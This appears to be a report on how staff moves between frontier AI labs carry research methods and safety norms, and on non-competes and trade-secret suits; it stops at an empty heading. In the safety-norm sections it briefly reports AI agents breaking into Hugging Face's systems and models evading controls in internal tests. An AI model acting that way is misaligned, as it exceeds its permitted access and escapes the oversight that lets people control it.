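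Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms increase effective compute about threefold a year and that training compute grows about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year in total. At that rate, a method that gets 10% more out of the lab's compute is worth at most 13 days of progress, and one that gets twice as much is worth about three months. A senior researcher who knew ten separate 10% improvements could move her new lab forward by about four months, but only if it had none of them. If it already had seven, she would move it forward by five or six weeks.

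Reasoning models suggest how much time a researcher who changes labs can save the new one (R − A). Shlegeris dates the work behind OpenAI's o1 to November 2023 at the latest, ten months before the company announced it. A lab that needed four months after the announcement, as DeepSeek did for R1, would have had a working version about 14 months after OpenAI's first success. If a lab that knows the method needs three months to train a model with it, a researcher who joined from OpenAI in November 2023 could have saved it up to 11 months. One who joined just after the announcement could have saved it about one month.

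For the whole 11 months to count, the method would have to be worth a twelvefold gain in compute. That is more than the combined gain from all the modern components that Gundlach and colleagues tested in their small Transformers. The early leaver would also have had to persuade her new employer to bet on a method before its success was public. According to another comment on *How useful is the information you get*, people inside a lab may work on an idea years before anyone there knows that it will succeed, and some of these ideas never do.

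A recruit's knowledge from her old lab does not speed up her new one if the new lab already has the same methods, if it lacks the chips to use them, or if she keeps strictly to her secrecy agreement, perhaps because of the lawsuits over departing staff. It can even slow the new lab down if she steers it away from a method that failed at her old lab but would now work.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that a senior researcher who moves between leading labs brings the new lab from zero to about four months of progress, and most such moves probably bring a few weeks or less. Almost a year is possible, but only for someone who knows a rare and important secret and leaves early. The range is rough because it rests on assumed numbers of methods and an average growth rate. If labs now progress twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a given improvement is worth half as many months.

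Later recruits from the same lab bring less new knowledge, because they know much of what earlier recruits knew. Seven of the eleven people in Zuckerberg's memo came from OpenAI, and the first few could have told Meta most of what the group knew about what had worked there. Later recruits still add skill, since seven people can do and teach more than one. These estimates also leave out what a recruit discovers after arriving, and those discoveries may be the main reason to hire a star.

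### Why exchanging staff narrows gaps

Researchers move in both directions between most pairs of labs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people behind frontier models as a small, dense network. It traces the ideas behind nearly every significant model through OpenAI, which had drawn mainly on the staff of Google Brain, a Google research group. It maps these connections but does not measure how much knowledge moved. Still, if the leading labs share so much history, each probably has only a modest number of methods that the others lack.

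Suppose the leading lab has ten equally useful methods that its rival lacks, and the rival has six that the leader lacks. If departing staff take half of each lab's exclusive methods to the other, the leader gains three and the rival gains five. The leader's advantage falls from four methods to two, but it is still ahead. In general, if a and b are the numbers of exclusive methods and a share s of them passes each way, the new gap is:

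(1 − s) × (a − b)

As long as s is below one, the gap between the two labs shrinks but their order stays the same. Both labs also have more methods than before, so the frontier moves forward.

The order can change if most of the moves go one way, or if the two labs differ in how well they use what they learn. If five methods pass to the rival and none come back, the rival has 11 methods and the leader has 10. Li and colleagues found that about 27% of the most central American companies in their network of AI workers' moves lost that position in an average year, compared with about 10% in the network of other workers' moves. Companies' positions in the market for AI talent are thus fairly unstable, although these figures don't directly measure whose models are best. A lab with far more chips may stay ahead whichever way the researchers go, especially if compute matters as much at the frontier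 as Mertens and colleagues estimate.

### How to measure it

An event study could test these estimates by following labs before and after many moves. A specialist in coding who moves from one lab to another should help her new employer catch up in coding more than in, say, mathematics. Researchers could therefore measure, for each skill and month, how many months the new lab trails the old one, and fit this equation:

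lag = pair-and-skill effect + skill-and-month effect + pair-and-month effect + Σ βₖ × (specialist arrived k months ago) + error

The pair-and-skill effect allows for long-standing differences between the two labs. The skill-and-month effect allows for skills in which every lab is improving, and the pair-and-month effect for changes that help all of one lab's work equally, such as new chips or a reorganisation. Each βₖ gives the change in the lag k months after the specialist arrived. It should be near zero before she arrives and negative afterwards. The effect should appear quickly and fade as other labs catch up if she mainly brought secrets, but build slowly and last if she brought skill.

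There are too few frontier labs and moves to do this well. Labs release only a few major models a year, so any estimate of the lag in a given month would be imprecise. If the typical error in the measured change were three months and a typical hire changed the lag by one month, the study would need about 70 independent moves to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The longest of Keenable's lists has only 48 moves, and many of the people on it moved together.

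Researchers also don't move at random. If Google decided to catch up in coding, it might hire specialists, buy better data and give the coding team more chips in the same month. All of the resulting improvement would be attributed to the specialists in the equation, because the extra resources would help coding more than other skills. Useful comparisons would need moves made for reasons unrelated to a lab's plans, such as a partner's new job in another city, and there are probably very few of those among senior researchers at frontier labs.

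A lab could learn more by listing its planned experiments before each recruit started and later checking which ones her advice had made unnecessary. But few labs are likely to keep such a record, because it would list what the recruit had revealed about her old employer's methods and would be strong evidence if that employer sued.

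## Whether safety norms move with people

A researcher who joins a new lab knows both her old lab's training recipes and how it decided that a model was safe enough to release. A safety norm is a shared expectation, in one lab or across several, about what people must test, disclose or hold back. People could shape these norms by founding a company and setting its habits early, by bringing practices from one employer to the next, or by protesting and resigning. Norms can also spread when nobody changes jobs, since labs read one another's policies, compete for the same customers and answer to the same governments.

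### What founders leave behind

The most detailed evidence on founders comes from Silicon Valley in the 1990s and does not concern AI. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) identified 676 technology companies that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. They approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Interviewers asked a founder of each company whether they had started with an organisational model in mind. They asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present, and asked a senior manager about personnel policies.

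About two-thirds of the founders could describe a model. They disagreed about what would keep employees (emotional attachment, interesting work or money), how to control the work, and whom to hire. Baron and colleagues used these differences to sort the companies into four types. Companies with the "star" model, for example, hired elite people for their long-term potential and gave them a lot of autonomy. Those with the "commitment" model hired people who would fit in and tried to make them feel like a family. The founder's model helped predict which personnel policies a company adopted later and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager.

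Founders were recalling their intentions years later and may have adjusted their accounts to suit what the company had become. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) provides good evidence against this. The founder's recalled model was strongly related to how heavily the company relied on administrators at the time of the interview, while the chief executive's current model was not. If people had been fitting their accounts to the present, the chief executive's should have matched it better.

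The founders' models often did not last, however. In a larger sample of 156 companies, 94 chief executives (60%) had the same type of model as the founder, but in 48 of those cases both had a mixture that fitted no recognised type. Among the 86 companies whose founder had a clear model, only 46 chief executives (53%) shared it. On a finer measure, the model had changed at 42 of the 60 companies (70%) that had appointed an outsider as chief executive, compared with 33 of the other 96 (34%). Outsiders may have brought their own ideas, or boards may have chosen outsiders because they already wanted a change.

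Abandoning the founder's model roughly tripled a company's rate of failure, but hiring an outsider had no clear effect of its own. However, there were only 28 failures, and some companies may have changed their model because they were already in trouble.

Founders' employment rules are probably more likely to last than their safety rules, because employees notice at once when managers treat them differently, and many resist. A rule about delaying a dangerous model has little effect on a company until it applies, when it may become a heavy burden. Stanford GSB (2007) reports that start-ups sometimes adopted stricter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Hannan added that bureaucratic models work better as a company grows. Frontier labs are growing fast and depend on investors, so their founders' habits are under both kinds of pressure.

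The founding groups of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all included people who said early on that advanced AI could be very dangerous. This shared concern alone can't explain why the three labs sometimes behave differently.

### How a safety framework reached twelve companies

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, became Anthropic's chief executive. Two years later Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. Other companies then published similar frameworks, so it is unusually easy to date the start of this norm.

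| Date | Step | What probably carried the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | People |
| 2023 | METR proposes the idea | People outside the labs |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic adopts the first framework | People, using METR's idea |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its own | Published text, competition and government requests |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its own | Published text and an approaching summit |
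| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at Seoul | Governments |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have published one | Governments and published text |

People mattered most when frontier safety policies were first introduced. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR itself with introducing the concept. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Anthropic was the first lab to try the idea, and its founders had hired many people who took the risks of frontier AI seriously. If those founders had stayed at OpenAI, that company might have adopted a policy first, or METR might have waited years for a willing lab. Their move could therefore have brought the first policy forward by years.

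OpenAI and Google DeepMind could adopt policies like Anthropic's without hiring its staff, because Anthropic's policy was public. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and that its policy encouraged both rivals to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, and governments were also pushing for such policies. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

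Governments probably had their largest effect on the companies that adopted safety frameworks later. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul promises on May 21, 2024, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Four more companies joined afterwards, bringing the total to 20. Only three of the 20 had a framework before the summit, and nine more had published one by December 2025, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. Both are far from the San Francisco job market where most well-known safety researchers change labs. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

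The frameworks differ in substance. In December 2025 METR checked the versions then in force for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for stopping development. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contained all nine. The other six contained between four and eight, and Cohere's had the fewest.

The rarest element, found in seven frameworks, is an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Careless testing can make a dangerous model look safe, and the skill to test well is hard to learn from a document. A lab may need help from someone who has done such testing before, as builders of the TEA laser needed help from someone who had already built one. But thorough testing is also expensive, which could explain equally well why so few frameworks include this element.

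### What competition did to the first framework

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, so the founders' norm changed while Amodei was still chief executive.

Competition was one reason. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also says that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. These reasons are plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could have given the same ones.

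On paper, the change weakened the norm about stopping but strengthened the one about disclosure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It recast some future ones as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of non-binding safety goals on which it would grade itself. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

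Competition can also make one lab's caution less useful to everyone else. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute in which Anthropic refused its requests on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses. If they are right, Anthropic's refusal affected which company supplied the models more than how the military could use them.

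The two companies seemed to swap roles that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In the same period, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This suggests that a lab's founding reputation is a poor guide to any particular decision, though it doesn't show which lab was more careful, because the models and risks were different.

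Incidents may change norms faster than founders or competitors do. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An anonymous source told Axios that the break-in set off a broader shift in thinking at several labs (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). This is one person's account, but it is easy to believe, because everyone in the industry heard the news at about the same time, without researchers having to move between labs to spread it.

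### Staff who protest or leave

The most successful staff protest at a frontier lab restored a chief executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned within days.

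The protest worked because nearly everyone joined it and had somewhere else to work. But it did not clearly help safety. OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to the company's mission rather than to investors, and its power to dismiss the chief executive was one of the company's main safeguards. The staff overrode the board's use of that power, and two directors with ties to AI safety and governance research left the board. Some employees were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The signatures don't show which motive mattered most.

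Staff had much less success in 2024. The year before, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. It also created a safety committee of the board and, after public criticism, dropped non-disparagement terms for departing staff. The departures may have helped bring about new oversight, but they did not restore the team.

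Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI later dismantled another group, its mission alignment team. Safety researchers who join product teams in such reorganisations may be closer to the decisions that matter, but they may also find it harder to object. Determining which happened would require records of what the researchers asked for and what they got.

A handful of safety researchers can leave without slowing a lab's capability work much, which weakens their bargaining position. Star researchers who build the models have more leverage. By the earlier calculation, a lab of 1,000 researchers would lose between 2% and 20% of its research effort if its ten best people left. If those ten threatened to leave over safety, the lab would find the threat hard to ignore at 20% but fairly easy to ignore at 2%.

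Warnings became more frequent in 2026. In February, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies spoke out, and some resigned in protest (Axios, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune (2026) report, on a resignation at Anthropic that month, quotes the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If this is true, some of the most influential people are already worried. Their concern is evidently not enough to stop a lab, and the person quoted said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

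*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. That is a lot for a news report, but it doesn't show what share of staff agree, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The worried employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted companies to stop training new models, and others discussed keeping the best models for internal use.

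Keeping models internal would change the norm about releasing them but not the norm about building them. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company said that staff pressure had led to these steps.

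Staff at both companies had the same fears, although one has a much stronger reputation for caution. Researchers who move between them may have spread the concern. But staff at both were watching powerful models evade controls in internal tests, so they could have reached the same view separately.

### Do departures drain safety or spread it?

When cautious people leave a lab, they may leave it less cautious, or they may teach caution to their new employer. The effect depends largely on how many such people each lab has. Suppose a lab needs six experienced testers to examine a model properly before release. If one lab has ten and another has two, four can move from the first to the second, and both will have enough. If the first lab had only eight, the same move would allow proper testing at the second lab but end it at the first.

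Cautious researchers tend to choose cautious labs, so they often leave the labs that need them. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). If most moves go that way, the gap between careful and careless labs will widen. Anthropic's founders may have both widened and narrowed this gap. OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded researchers when they left in 2021, but two years later it had a public example to follow that they had helped to create.

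Selection also makes it hard to learn anything from comparing labs. If Anthropic's employees are more cautious than OpenAI's, the company may have made them that way, or they may have applied because they already were. A lab that becomes more careful after hiring a safety leader may have hired her because its managers had already decided to be more careful. The studies of patents had the same problem.

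In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as head of preparedness, the person responsible for its work on dangerous capabilities. His move is a good example because he went to the lab with the less cautious reputation, and moves in that direction are the most likely to spread a safety norm. About six months later OpenAI slowed Astra, and one could easily credit him for that.

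But OpenAI had advertised the job before it chose Scandinaro, so it already wanted someone to do this work. The rule also predated his appointment, since OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, required safeguards during development for any model that reached a critical capability level. And the Hugging Face break-in had just given the company a strong reason to act. Scandinaro may still have mattered a great deal by persuading people to apply the rule when it was expensive. A determined individual could well make the most difference at that point, but outsiders have no record of those discussions.

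People who leave the labs altogether might spread norms further than those who move between them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is chief scientist at Guidelight AI Standards, which graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. According to ZURB, OpenAI came first with three points out of five, and Anthropic and Meta came last. Someone in his position can press five companies at once, as Barnes did with the idea of a framework. But he has no authority inside any of them, and a lab can ignore a bad grade.

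### Rules from outside

Governments can ask every company to adopt the same practice at the same time, regardless of who founded it or works there. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) agreed on dates for carrying out an accord they had signed with the White House in September. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

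The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This wording closely matches the summer's incidents, which probably influenced it more than any researcher's change of job did.

If all six companies have auditors by January, the accord will almost certainly be the reason, because ordinary job moves would not produce six auditors in a month. Meeting the deadline for internal teams would be weaker evidence of the accord's effect at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have employed safety researchers for years and could meet it without changing anything. It would be stronger evidence at Nvidia and SpaceX.

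The accord also leaves a lot to the people inside each company. It is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A team of three with no power to delay a release might count as an internal safety team. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had a similar concern about the Seoul promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that he welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them.

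California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer still decides how to set its thresholds and what to do when a model crosses them. A law like this can keep a framework in place after the people who wrote it leave, but it can't guarantee that their successors will write a strict one.

Outside rules may in turn cause more people to move. Six companies now need both safety teams and auditors, and many of the people with suitable experience work at a few labs. If the auditors recruit from those labs, former employees will be checking their old colleagues' work. They would know where to look, but some might be reluctant to criticise friends or former managers.

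### How to measure the transmission of norms

A study of safety hires would need a dated list of what each lab does in practice. The list should include which dangerous abilities the lab tests for, how long testers have before a release, how much compute they get, who can delay a launch and how often anyone has done so. Published frameworks are a poor substitute because a company can easily copy a rival's wording without changing how it works.

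Researchers could check whether a lab that hires someone from a competitor adopts that competitor's safety practices. Suppose OpenAI lacks twelve safety practices, six used only by Anthropic and six used only by Google DeepMind. It hires a senior person from Anthropic, and over the next two years it adopts four of Anthropic's practices and one of Google DeepMind's. A general decision to be more careful should have led it to adopt about the same number from each, so the difference of three is a rough estimate of how many practices the recruit brought.

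That estimate would be too high if OpenAI hired her because it already admired Anthropic's methods. Researchers should therefore check whether the changes began before she arrived, and ask staff who first proposed each one. They should also check whether the practices she had run at Anthropic lapsed after she left, because in that case the move weakened safety there while spreading safety practices to OpenAI.

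There are few senior safety hires, so one or two unusual cases could decide the result. Including junior staff would help, especially those who moved for reasons unrelated to either lab's policies. The six companies' auditors could provide much of the data if they all recorded safety practices in the same format from the start, but the accord does not call for this.

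## Non-competes, secrecy agreements and trade secrets

The law affects how soon a researcher can take her knowledge to a rival, and whether she may criticise the lab she left. A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, has refused to enforce most such terms since 1872. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than needed to protect the employer's legitimate interests.

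Many British employers also use garden leave, in which a departing employee stays home on full pay through a long notice period. Other tools limit what employees can reveal or say, but not where they can work.

| Tool | What it prevents | In California | In Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | Joining a rival for a set time | Void, except for people who sell a business | Valid if reasonable |
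| Garden leave | Starting a new job during the notice period | Rare, since most staff can resign at once | Common |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Revealing confidential information | Valid, unless so broad that it works as a non-compete | Valid |
| Non-disparagement term | Criticising the company | Valid, with exceptions such as unlawful acts at work | Valid, except against protected whistleblowing |
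| Trade secret suit | Taking or using secrets | Available | Available |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. US federal law lets a judge stop someone from using a secret, but not from taking a new job. To limit what the person does in that job, the judge needs evidence that they are likely to misuse the secret, not just that they know it. A researcher at OpenAI can therefore resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, as long as she takes no files and keeps what she knows confidential.

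TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes non-competes that keep DeepMind staff in London from joining rivals for months, especially people who work on Gemini. Some senior researchers get a full year of paid leave. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year, and called that "forever in AI".

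These terms have not stopped people from leaving DeepMind. Anthropic hired 22 in 2025, although DeepMind now hires about two people for each one who leaves, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind might have lost even more people without the restrictions, or the restrictions might have deterred some recruits. These figures can't show which, particularly as some of DeepMind's staff work in California.

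### Where reform stands

The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes in April 2024. Opponents sued almost immediately, and even Techdirt's *FTC Bans Non-Competes, Sparks Instant Lawsuit* (2024), which welcomed the policy, doubted that the agency had the authority. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, and the agency abandoned its appeal in September 2025. That leaves regulation to the states, and Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* reports a wave of new state laws for healthcare workers. The rule's failure matters little for frontier AI, because most leading American labs are in California, where non-competes were already largely unenforceable.

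Britain may change its law, but had not done so by late 2026. In September, 22 founders and executives, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, called for limits on non-competes, garden leave and long notice periods. They described labour mobility as "a classic collective action problem" (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). Each company would gain if all of them dropped the restrictions, but none wants to do so alone.

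Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. The government had consulted on several options in 2025, but his announcement did not specify which it would choose (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Finance and consulting groups want the government to reform non-competes rather than scrap them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget later that month did little to settle the matter (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

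A ban on non-competes alone might achieve little. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead. A researcher serving a year's notice at home is as unavailable to rivals as one with a year's non-compete, although her employer has to pay her. A company that spends billions on compute can easily afford a year's salary to keep a well-informed person away from its rivals. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods, according to InternetUA's *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the plan.

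### Do non-competes slow people down?

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known argument against non-competes in 1999. Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston, had looked like equals in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley then pulled far ahead. Others had credited its open culture, which Gilson thought the law had made possible. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so engineers in California could change jobs freely and take their know-how with them. Every firm lost some secrets this way but also gained from its neighbors. California's rule was decades older than its electronics industry, so the industry's success can't have produced the rule.

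But the two regions differ in many ways besides their contract law. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of the argument in 2006, using data from 1994 to 2001 from a monthly US government survey of households. On average, about 2% of college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers each month. Working in Silicon Valley raised the rate by 0.8 percentage points, or about 40%. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed jobs unusually often, which fits an effect of state law. But workers in the state's other industries did not, so the law can't be the whole explanation. It may matter only in industries where companies compete hard for one another's staff, as they do in AI.

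Michigan offers stronger evidence because its law changed apparently by accident. When legislators replaced an old antitrust statute in 1985, they seem not to have noticed that it contained the state's ban on non-competes. Employers could suddenly enforce them. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with those in states that still did not enforce non-competes, before and after the change. They reported in 2009 that the change made Michigan inventors about 8% less likely to switch employers. The effect was about twice as large for inventors who had firm-specific skills or worked in a narrow technical field.

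Patents show a move only if an inventor files one before and one after it, and Michigan's car industry was going through other upheavals, though the three researchers tried to account for them. If 100 researchers a year would otherwise leave a lab for other employers, 92 would still leave after an 8% fall. A specialist in training very large models probably resembles the narrow specialists more, but even after a 16% fall, 84 would leave.

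In a later study, Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's switch to enforcing non-competes pushed inventors towards states that did not enforce them, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to leave. A country that enforces non-competes may therefore lose the researchers it most wants to keep.

Hawaii did the opposite in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated that the ban raised job mobility by 11% and new employees' pay by 4%. Hawaii has a small technology industry, so the estimate may not apply to London, but it is close to the Michigan result.

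None of this shows that more movement produces more innovation. A company might invest less in research if its staff can take the results to a rival. Raffaele Conti (2014) found some support for this: companies took on riskier research projects where courts enforced non-competes more strictly. But *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, suggests that stricter enforcement reduces innovation overall. Using many changes in state law, they found that an average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16–19% fewer patents over the next ten years, and that the drop was not limited to worthless or defensive patents.

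A 16–19% loss of patents looks large next to an 8% fall in mobility. Part of the difference may arise because non-competes also stop people from founding startups. The patent loss is not a direct measure of lost AI capability, because the best-funded labs keep many of their methods secret and much of their progress comes from compute. But it is still a good reason for a country that hopes to grow new AI companies to weaken non-competes.

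### What companies sue over

A lab that can't stop a researcher from joining a rival can still sue if it thinks she took trade secrets. The best-known precedent is from self-driving cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he founded a startup that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Waymo had a strong case partly because downloads leave records.

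In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired Li and others to get xAI's source code and other secrets.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on June 15, 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not let it try again (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). The ruling does not clear Li. It requires a lab to plausibly allege that its rival knowingly obtained or used the secrets, not just that the rival hired someone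 who may have taken them. That puts much of the legal risk on the researcher who moves.

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* reports that the alleged aim was to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. According to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees* (2026), Apple says one of the two kept a company laptop and used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential hardware files. Axios reports that Apple also alleges OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get information from job candidates. The suit was still open at the last report, in October 2026.

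In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, so even if Apple is right about all 13 people it has accused, they are about 3% of the total. OpenAI then told the court that a former worker had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate before deciding whether to countersue (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

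The detailed allegations in these cases are mostly about files, code and designs, which an ordinary engineer can copy as easily as a star can. Lawsuits therefore protect the lab knowledge that depends least on exceptional people. Research taste is not a trade secret, and a company would find it very hard to prove that a former employee's good advice came from the company's failed experiments.

### A longer lead or a faster frontier

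Delaying a researcher's move to a rival makes the secrets she brings less useful. By the earlier estimate, someone who left OpenAI for a rival in November 2023 could have saved it up to 11 months on reasoning models. After six months of garden leave, she could have saved it at most five. After a year, she would have saved it nothing, because it would have been about to finish without her. Her skill and taste would still be useful, but the rival would have waited a year for them.

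The delay also reduces the total amount of frontier research, because someone on garden leave does no research for anyone. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers leave each year and each spends six months on leave, the industry loses 25 researcher-years of work annually, or 2.5% of what the lab's researchers could do.

In the earlier example, two labs exchanged staff who passed on half of each lab's exclusive methods, which cut the leader's advantage from four methods (ten against six) to two. If non-competes reduce the share passed on to a quarter, the advantage falls only to three. But the leader has 11.5 methods on average instead of 13, so its models are worse than they would have been. Limits on movement therefore preserve more of the lead but slow progress at the frontier.

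That result assumes that both labs restrict their staff. If only the leader does, it gains three of the rival's methods and the rival gains an average of 2.5 of the leader's, so the leader ends up 4.5 methods ahead. If only the rival does, the leader gains 1.5 methods and the rival gains five, so the leader ends up only half a method ahead. A non-compete therefore helps the lab that uses it, whether that lab is ahead or behind. Among the leading labs, mainly DeepMind's staff are bound by non-competes under British law, and DeepMind spent much of 2026 trying to catch up, so these contracts may well have narrowed the leaders' margin.

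Some people value a longer lead because it could give a lab time to be cautious. A lab that is six months ahead could spend three months on extra testing and still release first. But the lab has to want to use its lead that way, and a contract protects the lead just as well if it doesn't.

A lead may also disappear too quickly to be of much use. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that safety rules shouldn't be sacrificed for speed because AI advantages don't last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That gap is in test scores, so it doesn't show how far apart the systems are in time. Still, distillation, published papers and independent discovery would keep narrowing leads even if nobody changed jobs. Non-competes might extend a lead by weeks, or by a few months when one lab has an important secret,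 but they can't make it secure.

Safety practice would also spread more slowly. Someone who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities could move from Anthropic to OpenAI at once, but might have to wait a year to join a rival after leaving DeepMind's London office. Labs could exempt safety staff from the restrictions, but they may be reluctant to because people who test unreleased models know what those models can do.

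Non-competes also make it harder for staff to threaten to quit. When more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2023 threatening to leave for Microsoft, the threat was credible because Microsoft could have hired them immediately. If they had been bound by one-year non-competes, many would probably have hesitated to sign, since a year away from AI research can damage a career. Paid garden leave weakens the threat less, because the employer would have to pay hundreds of people who weren't working.

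### Who may speak after leaving

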